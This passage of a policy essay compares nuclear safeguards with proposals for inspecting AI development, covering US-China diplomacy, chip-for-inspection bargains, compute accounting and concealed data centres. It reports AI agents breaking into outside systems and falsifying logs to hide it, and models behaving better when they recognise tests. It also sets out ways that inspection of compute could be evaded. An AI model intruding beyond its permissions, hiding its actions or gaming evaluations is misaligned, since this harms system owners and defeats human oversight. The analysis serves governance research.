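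These conclusions rest on very few cases. In 1968 fear of proliferation, American influence, the promise of technology and a countable material were all present, so nobody can be sure that the treaty would have succeeded if one had been missing. The aviation audits show that international inspection does not always require a countable material, but they do not show that West Germany would have admitted nuclear inspectors without one.

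Lawyers disagree about whether the missing legal duty is a cause or a result. Hibbs, a policy analyst, attributes the end of the agency's safety inspections to the lack of treaty obligations. But governments chose not to write such obligations in 1968 or 1994, so their absence needs explaining too. Meserve, a lawyer and regulator, wants to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety to give the agency a right to inspect, though he expects this to take years of difficult negotiation. In the same IAEA collection Stephen Burns, another lawyer who chaired the American regulator, puts more faith in voluntary peer review, cooperation between regulators and gradual harmonisation of their rules. He accepts that progress may be "more incremental than revolutionary". If the main obstacle is that powerful states have too little interest in inspecting one another's reactors, Burns's plan is more realistic,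 and Meserve's amendment would probably meet the same opponents as Switzerland's.

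## Political reasons applied to AI: who would accept inspection, and in exchange for what

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, proposed an international body like the IAEA to oversee advanced AI. Academics had discussed the idea since at least 2019, and it is now a regular part of the debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Between them, these works cover the first attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Writers who take the IAEA as their model want a body that would promote safe use, set standards, do research, apply safeguards and help states cooperate. Most also give reasons why the model might not fit.

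These proposals mostly take the safeguards half of the nuclear regime and apply it to safety as well. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes a typical version in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He wants inspectors to do the equivalent of safeguards work, which means knowing where the largest data centres are and checking that no chips go missing and that nobody smuggles out a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But they would also audit AI systems against safety and security standards, whereas the IAEA can review a reactor's safety only when a government invites it. Writers on domestic rules draw instead on the national oversight used for reactor safety, and look to bodies such as the American regulators of reactors and airlines.

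### The countries that would have to sign

The NPT left the countries that already had nuclear weapons almost free of inspection. In AI, American companies lead and Chinese ones are close behind, so an agreement modeled on the NPT would exempt the systems that people most want to inspect.

An NPT-style bargain could still help if the main danger were the spread of dangerous AI to more countries. Hatz describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues called "NPT+", which would limit that spread, set norms for using advanced AI and share its benefits. The United States and China could agree to this while keeping inspectors out of their own laboratories, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept them out of their weapons plants. But it would not reduce the risk of accidents in the leading countries, and the AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 belonged to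 American companies.

To cover that risk, the United States and China would have to inspect each other, and the closest precedent is nuclear arms control. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The treaty bound both sides, and either could withdraw if the other cheated. But the superpowers did not agree to this until 42 years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

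Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what would make AI stable. Events in 2026 mostly support this view. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Inspection might slow the United States down, and China might see inspection as a way to keep China in second place.

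Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Donald Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

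The fact that private companies build most advanced AI is a smaller obstacle to the IAEA model than it looks. Critics also object that governments, by contrast, controlled nuclear technology from the start, but West Germany's nuclear industry included private firms that worried about their trade secrets. Under INFCIRC/153, the government was responsible for accounting for nuclear material and for letting inspectors in. Governments need a domestic law to do this, so the United States would have to pass one before it could promise foreign inspectors access to an AI company, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

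Some AI companies now want rules more than their government does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of new models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. In 1967, by contrast, industry feared inspection while the American government pressed for it. Company support would make inspection easier to carry out, but companies cannot sign a treaty.

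### Chips as the thing to trade

The NPT promised its parties a share in peaceful nuclear technology and forbade them to supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. Several AI proposals copy this exchange, with advanced chips in place of uranium. Companies need these chips in very large numbers to train and run the most capable models. One such proposal is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". As Hatz describes it, participating states would regulate their most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

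The sellers of chips are in a stronger position than the sellers of reactors, who had to compete for orders. Brundage points out that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC uses. Governments that control this supply could block sales to any country that did not admit inspectors to its data centres. A government with no chip industry might well accept, as buyers of American reactors accepted safeguards in the 1960s.

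The United States already refuses many sales, but it has not offered to lift its restrictions in return for inspection. In November 2026 Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits further, including on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump then said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, although he had not yet discussed it with his advisers. He also suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" and had let other countries catch up, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. If he imposes that ban on data centres, the United States will have less to offer even to friendly governments.

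China would be harder to persuade. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 because the country was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Even if he is right about the gap, threatening to stop H200 sales would put little pressure on a country that is ordering few of them. Chinese leaders would also notice that a deal on these terms left the United States ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to the same concern, and expect rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead as unfair.

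Nuclear history gives another reason for doubt. Access to technology did little to persuade West Germany or Japan to accept inspection. American protection did much more, but Washington cannot offer China protection against the United States.

Access to models could be part of the exchange too, but its value depends on how a company provides it. A company can cut off customers who use a model on its own computers, but customers who have the weights can copy the model and keep running it for as long as they have chips. Reactor suppliers could at least threaten to withhold the next load of fuel. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Hatz, consider the release of weights a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

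Countries that depend on American technology could therefore accept inspection in exchange for chips. They are in roughly the position of the non-nuclear-weapon states of 1968. China is much less likely to accept that exchange, and chips give nobody a reason to inspect the United States.

### The break-ins of 2026

An AI agent is a program that can carry out a series of steps on its own, such as searching websites, writing code and running it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its systems' hacking skills, agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done. The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. Anthropic reported that its agents had also hacked into other companies' systems,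 according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

These incidents had some of the features that made Chernobyl a turning point. An accident in one country reached the systems of another, and the people in charge had not expected it. Public alarm followed, and governments acted within months. On 25 September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and four days later six American companies signed safety promises at the White House.

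But none of these break-ins is known to have killed anyone or caused physical damage. Chernobyl also embarrassed the government most likely to resist new rules, while the 2026 incidents did not embarrass Washington. Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for the concern, Hindustan Times reported. Before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed.

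Three Mile Island is a closer comparison. That accident injured nobody, and the two treaties proposed after it were not adopted until after Chernobyl, by which time experts had prepared much of the content. If AI incidents follow this pattern, the drafts officials write now could matter more than anything their governments sign this year. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, add a warning from the 1940s, when the atomic bomb made radical plans for international control respectable for a few years but governments failed to agree before the Cold War hardened.

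Like the neighbours of a badly run reactor, Australia had no treaty right to examine how OpenAI had tested or contained its agents. Unlike those neighbours, it could restrict the company's services in its own market, much as a government can refuse an airline, because AI companies sell across borders. The threat of losing customers might make a company more careful. But a ban would not keep agents out the way it keeps out an airline's aircraft, because they could still reach Australian computers over the internet.

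### The incident channel and the 1986 convention

After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American one calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

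The channel resembles the early notification convention of 1986 in purpose. It is much less developed.

| | Early notification convention, 1986 | US-China incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins | The United States and China |
| Legal form | Treaty | Parallel announcements |
| What sets off a report | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Not publicly defined |
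| What to report | What happened, when and where, then the cause, size and spread | Not announced |
| Who receives it | The IAEA and the states that may be affected | Not announced |
| Disputes | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out | No procedure announced |

The missing definition matters, but it would not by itself make the channel useless, since the 1986 convention has no radiation threshold either. The specialists VOA interviewed would draw the line in different places. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

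If the portal in the Australian breach had been Chinese, Triolo's rule would have required the Americans to call Beijing as soon as they knew. Chan's might not have required a call unless the breach had done serious damage. Because the portal was Australian, the channel would not have applied under either rule. The 1986 convention, by contrast, entitles any party that might be affected to a warning.

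A government has to know about an incident before it can warn another, which is harder when a private company like OpenAI runs the technology than when the state does, as at Chernobyl. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the major companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other country. They would probably also need technical staff. The convention's drafters had an easier task, because governments already licensed their reactors and the IAEA could pass the messages on.

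The channel could, however, help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which the nuclear convention did not need to do. Nobody was likely to mistake the fallout from Chernobyl for an attack, but a swarm of AI agents breaking into a power company's computers would look like one. In this respect the channel is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 to avoid war by misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' preview of the talks, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

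Reporting a nuclear accident does a government little harm, but reporting an AI incident could do more, since it might reveal what an unreleased model can do or how a company protects it. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The first round of the AI dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of US-China trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Because the officials who discuss AI risks also deal with tariffs and chips, they could trade concessions on one for concessions on another. But the AI talks could also suffer if the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027, breaks down.

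Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Regulators do roughly the same at the review meetings of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, though AI has no treaty that requires anyone to attend or answer questions. Even exchanging methods can be risky. Ding, in a study that Hatz reviews, found that the United States had needed a high degree of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, because both sides risked exposing sensitive information.

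Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next US-China talks should cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the subject from warning to prevention. Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to make the same move on nuclear safety.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to create some shared safety mechanisms. Bessent said more specifically that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they would still have to decide what counts as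 a major operation. An oral understanding like this meets none of the four requirements for a binding rule.

The United States and China set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. In early December, Trump and Xi were preparing for their fourth meeting of the year. The two countries' armed forces were also still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Military accidents are a much older problem than AI incidents, and the two armed forces already meet regularly about them.

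### Who answers for a model

In the United States, AI companies have so far taken on most of the role that a national regulator plays for reactors. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to bring in an independent external auditor, and to have their boards oversee the work.

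The promises respond to the summer's break-ins. The companies promise that their tools will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the auditors will assess whether the systems work as their designers intended. This gives designers much influence over the standard they are judged by. An inspector who checked only whether the Chernobyl reactor worked as its designers intended would have found little wrong with its control rods, because the flaw was in their design.

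El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy, but nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The group's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February 2027, and Clayton has said the group will review existing law and consider what Congress could do. For now, the accord is weaker than the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which at least obliges countries that join it to have a regulator and to ban running a plant without a licence.

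American states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which sets similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws could supply part of the domestic reporting that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs, but they require companies to inform the state, not the federal officials who would have to contact Beijing. California also does not require a licence to build a model.

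The European Union has the strongest powers to inspect AI. Its AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on the most capable ones. From August 2026 the European Commission can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model itself, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can test an American company's model, although it has no reactor safety inspectors to send to a French power station. Companies accept this, as foreign airlines accept inspection, because they want to sell in Europe.

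Under all these rules, as with reactors, each government still decides what is safe enough on its own territory or market, and does not have to answer to other governments for the models its companies build. The EU can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it has no right to inspect one that a company uses only in its laboratories in California.

### Iran and the case for inspection

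Brundage favours an IAEA for AI, so his doubts about it carry more weight. Writing during the bombing of Iran, he observed that hardly anyone disputed the agency's main findings about the country. The inspectors had done their job, but that did not prevent the war. He argues that a similar body for AI could establish what a country was doing, but could not settle what to do when a government refused to follow the rules, or when the rules covered only the worst risks.

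Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, yet the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. In AI, inspectors might track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, each of which costs billions of dollars. Tracking the top hundred would be much harder, and inspectors might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year from a bomb. He suggests that a dangerous step in AI might take hours or even seconds, though he accepts that it might take months.

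Safeguards have always had a milder version of the timing problem, since a prepared state could make weapon parts before inspectors noticed that plutonium was missing. Governments still accepted inspection because even late discovery made cheating riskier. Brundage is too generous in crediting the IAEA with helping to prevent another accident on Chernobyl's scale, because the agency has no right to inspect reactor safety. Fukushima also received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international accident scale, although it released much less radioactivity.

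Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher whose work Hatz reviews, points to the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement and to the lack of agreement about the risks of AI. Enforcement would be even harder for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA reports breaches to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could never punish either of them. An agreement between them would have to rely on what each could do to the other, such as cutting off chips, ending its own compliance or publishing evidence of a breach. Nuclear arms control worked this way, and such agreements fail once either side decides it would be better off without them.

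Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, objects that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies and other non-state actors do much of the research. His objection is strongest against a treaty that tries to cover everyone. In 1968 a government could be fairly sure that nobody on its territory was enriching uranium without its knowledge. Governments today cannot be as sure about software, so they might be reluctant to accept legal responsibility for everything their citizens do with AI.

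The advocates' best argument is that the two leading countries share some fears, such as agents escaping their makers' control and AI helping terrorists make a biological weapon. Brundage thinks governments could agree on a minimum set of safety and security rules and audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power. Each side would then know that the other was following the rules, and would feel less pressure to abandon caution. Baker, in another of the works Hatz reviews, argues that governments could make checking AI about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons was, if they concentrated on chips and began developing the methods early.

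A common fear was enough for the superpowers to agree on inspections in 1968 because the inspections would apply to other countries. An AI agreement would require the United States and China to accept inspection themselves, and each still hopes to gain more by moving ahead. That could change if an accident did serious harm in both countries, or if both stopped believing they could win the race. Some companies may accept inspectors sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, but both can withdraw the invitation, as a government can with an IAEA safety mission.

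## Technical reasons applied to AI: what an inspector could count

Governments accepted nuclear inspectors partly because the inspectors had plutonium and uranium to count. An AI agreement would need something else to count, and researchers have mostly looked at the chips that run AI models, the computing used to train them, the electricity that data centres use, and the weights of finished models.

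### What would take the place of plutonium

Nothing in AI has all the properties that make plutonium well suited to inspection. Few plants can make plutonium, instruments can detect its radiation, nobody can copy it, and a thief who takes 8 kg leaves the store 8 kg short.

| | Scarce | Visible | Hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, a few firms control the supply | In their thousands, but not singly | Yes |
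| Training compute | Only as far as chips are | Only while the chips are running | No, others can repeat the work, often more cheaply |
| Data-centre power | No | Above about 10 megawatts | Yes |
| Model weights | Only while the owner keeps them secret | No | No |

Of the inputs to AI, chips come closest to something an inspector could count, since training data and algorithms take up almost no physical space. Chip production depends on TSMC and ASML, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three firms make the high-speed memory the chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that high-end AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space, so inspectors could watch them without prying into much else.

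A chip is not radioactive, as Hatz notes, so a single one is easy to hide. A more important difference is that plutonium used in a bomb is missing from the store, while a chip that has spent three months on a forbidden training run is still in its rack when the inspector arrives. In this respect a chip resembles a centrifuge, which can make reactor fuel one week and bomb material the next. Counting chips therefore shows who could train a large model, but not whether anyone did.

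Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is closer to what governments care about. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) need its strictest rules, and California's law starts at 10^26. But calculations, unlike nuclear material, can't be weighed afterwards. Inspectors used samples to show that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false, but no established test shows how many operations went into a finished model, so inspectors would need the data centre's meters and records.

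An inspector would most like to control a model's weights, but would have the least chance of doing so. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, so nothing would be missing from an inventory.

### Krawec's 24 tools

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, whereas most critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue from general differences between the technologies. Some of the tools handle information that states provide, some handle what inspectors collect, and some handle material from other sources, such as news reports. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent that would apply to developing models or to computing hardware.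 Krawec rated the equivalents by how hard they would be to build, whether they need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to use them, and how soon they could start.

Krawec rates the agency's Open Source Information System highest of the three tools discussed in detail. This database collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. An independent group could build a public version for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without permission from any government or company.

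Voluntary reporting gets a middle rating. States can tell the IAEA about trade and small transactions that their agreements do not require them to declare, and can report monthly instead of once a year. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities, risks and tests. They could also report incidents, misuse and the results of outside audits, but this would be voluntary.

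The physical inventory listing, the itemised list of nuclear material that operators draw up for the material balance, has the lowest rating of the three. An AI version would list the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre, and the company would send it to inspectors in confidence. Companies presumably have most of this information already, but no international body has the authority to demand it.

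So the tool closest to plutonium accounting rates worst for a political rather than a technical reason. The ratings also favour tools that could be started soon, which is a different test from whether they would detect cheating. The IAEA would probably have learned little about Iraq's secret programme before 1991 from a database of public information. Krawec recognises that such a database would have incomplete coverage, and recommends comparing public sources with company disclosures and outside measurements, as the agency does. There are also no formal standards for verifying AI development, so Krawec proposes starting with an international research initiative rather than a new treaty body.

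### Accounting for chip time

Baker and colleagues' work on verifying compute starts from the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company's declared training runs happened as described, and that it did no other training, either in the data centres they knew about or in hidden ones.

For known data centres, the proposal is "compute accounting", which resembles a material balance with chip time in place of plutonium. Electricity meters on the servers show how many hours the chips ran. Inspectors then work out how many of those hours the declared work explains:

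Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's top speed per hour × the share of top speed it could reach)

The hard part is estimating the share of its top speed that a chip reaches, which may be anything from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the task, the hardware and the software. If inspectors accepted a company's claim that its software was inefficient, the company could secretly use the supposedly idle capacity for a second training run. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors assume close to the best achievable efficiency.

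Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, and its top speed is roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the company's software reaches 40 per cent of that speed, the run performs about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors who think 50 per cent was possible will calculate that the run needed only 17.3 million chip-hours. The other 4.3 million would be enough for another 6 × 10^24 operations at 40 per cent of top speed, and inspectors would find this gap even if the company had hidden nothing.

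Like a gap in plutonium accounts, the missing chip-hours need an explanation. The IAEA begins by asking the state for clarification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). AI inspectors could also check whether the chips' power use over time matched the declared work, or rerun random samples of that work on computers that both sides had checked. These computers could be set up to report only whether the results matched, which would protect trade secrets as the accounting boundaries in nuclear plants do. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that a data centre shut down while they investigated. That would be expensive, but it would stop any violation there at once, whereas closing a reprocessing plant does not bring back plutonium that has already left.

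Compute accounting is one part of a larger scheme. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using the human sources fairly quickly. The technical ones could probably be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress.

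Some of that work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a data centre's network traffic for later checking, though it is still only a schematic design. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that rules on AI in data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Governments would need to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides could verify. This forecast is compatible with Baker and colleagues' caution, because it assumes the investment they say is still needed.

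### Finding the data centre nobody declared

Iraq hid its weapons programme in buildings that inspectors did not visit, and an AI programme could be hidden the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten count up to a hundred ideas for verification in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But after comparing eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most concentrate on stopping violations at monitored sites and pay less attention to finding hidden sites.

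Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that something like a million of the world's advanced AI chips, out of about 20.2 million, could stay hidden. The research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the total to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest. Governments that can demand sales records should do better.

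Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, because such sites have unusually large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

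Electricity records would similarly be less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025, so an agency of similar size could visit each of these sites at least twice a year. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than a tenth of a megawatt, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity.

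These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### A threshold that moves

The size at which a hidden data centre becomes a concern depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, and that amount falls as researchers find more efficient methods. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later.

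At 40 per cent of top speed, 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. Three years later, about 1,200 would be enough. The data centre would shrink from 32 megawatts, large enough to find by satellite, to 1.2 megawatts, small enough to pass for an ordinary commercial building. It would fall below the 10,000-chip limit after little more than a year. By the third year, the 4.3 million missing chip-hours in the earlier example would be enough to train the whole model.

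Published estimates vary on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI task. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computing needed for one image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

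| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | 10^26 operations after three years | Time to fall from 32,000 chips to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 2.1 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 24 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 | 8 months |

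After three years, the slowest and fastest rates give results that differ by a factor of about thirty, so nobody could write a reliable schedule of future thresholds into a treaty. The estimates also describe past progress on particular measures, which may not predict when a dangerous ability becomes cheap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites research finding that some important improvements work differently in small and large training runs. A small hidden cluster might therefore not get the full benefit of better methods.

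Physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. The IAEA has used a figure of 8 kg of plutonium since 1977, and Cochran argues that it should be about 1 kg, a factor of eight lower. If the training compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of eight in less than two years. Proposals for AI agreements also disagree much more about the initial threshold. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the level above which training would be banned ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand.

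Governments could keep lowering the threshold, as Euratom has updated its radiation limits, but each cut would bring in more and smaller data centres. They could also try to slow the research that makes training cheaper. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, lists 28 ways to check a ban on such research. But Scher also reports that about half the innovations behind two well-known language models needed fewer than eight H100 chips, too few to find by any known method. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips, so a ban would be easier to check at that stage.

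A compute threshold would still be useful. The first company to reach a new capability will probably use more compute than later ones, so inspectors could learn what had become possible before others could do it with less. They might have only a year or two to act.

### Judging how a model will behave

Even an exact record of chip time would not show whether a model was safe, just as a count of fuel assemblies does not show whether a reactor's pumps work. At most, inspectors could use it to decide which models to examine.

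*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, but that verifying an AI system's capabilities requires an inspector as capable as the system. This claim is too strong for tests with a clear result, such as whether a model can break into a practice computer, but more convincing when the question is whether a model is deliberately hiding something.

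Tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. If a model breaks into a practice computer, inspectors know that it can. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions and tools it was given, and someone else may later succeed with different ones.

Models can also recognise tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported training models not to act covertly against their instructions. After the training, the models acted covertly much less often, but they had also become more aware of being tested, which probably explained part of the improvement. A reactor's cooling system works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. If a model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind will add little, because the model may recognise those too.

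Inspectors might instead read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, had become a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Researchers are also trying to infer what a model is doing from its internal calculations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that these methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. A treaty would need such evidence, because a government accused of releasing an unsafe model would bring its own experts.

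### Duties that an inspector could check

Nuclear safeguards check what states declare and tolerate some imprecision. An AI treaty could similarly require governments to make their companies do things outsiders can verify, without setting a common safety standard.

Reporting incidents is one such duty. A treaty could define a reportable incident and set a deadline, as the IAEA did in 1960 when it gave states 48 hours to report a major radiation accident. Inspectors could compare the reports with the company's records, and victims of a break-in could come forward. The definition would need care. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim. The company's records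 may also be unreliable, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, a problem with no parallel in plutonium accounting. Inspectors would need copies that the agents could not alter.

A treaty could also require a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hatz describes a proposal to make AI developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, a principle borrowed from reactor regulation. Inspectors could check that the company finished the document before release, ran the tests, and tested the same model it released. They would find it much harder to judge whether the argument was right. An argument can be wrong even when the people making it believe it, as may well have been the case with the Japanese government's assurances about reactor safety before Fukushima.

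Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, could check whether such documents are accurate. As a precedent, Scher cites the safety inspectors who have worked full-time at every nuclear power plant in the United States since 1978. They work for a national regulator, and the IAEA has never had an equivalent.

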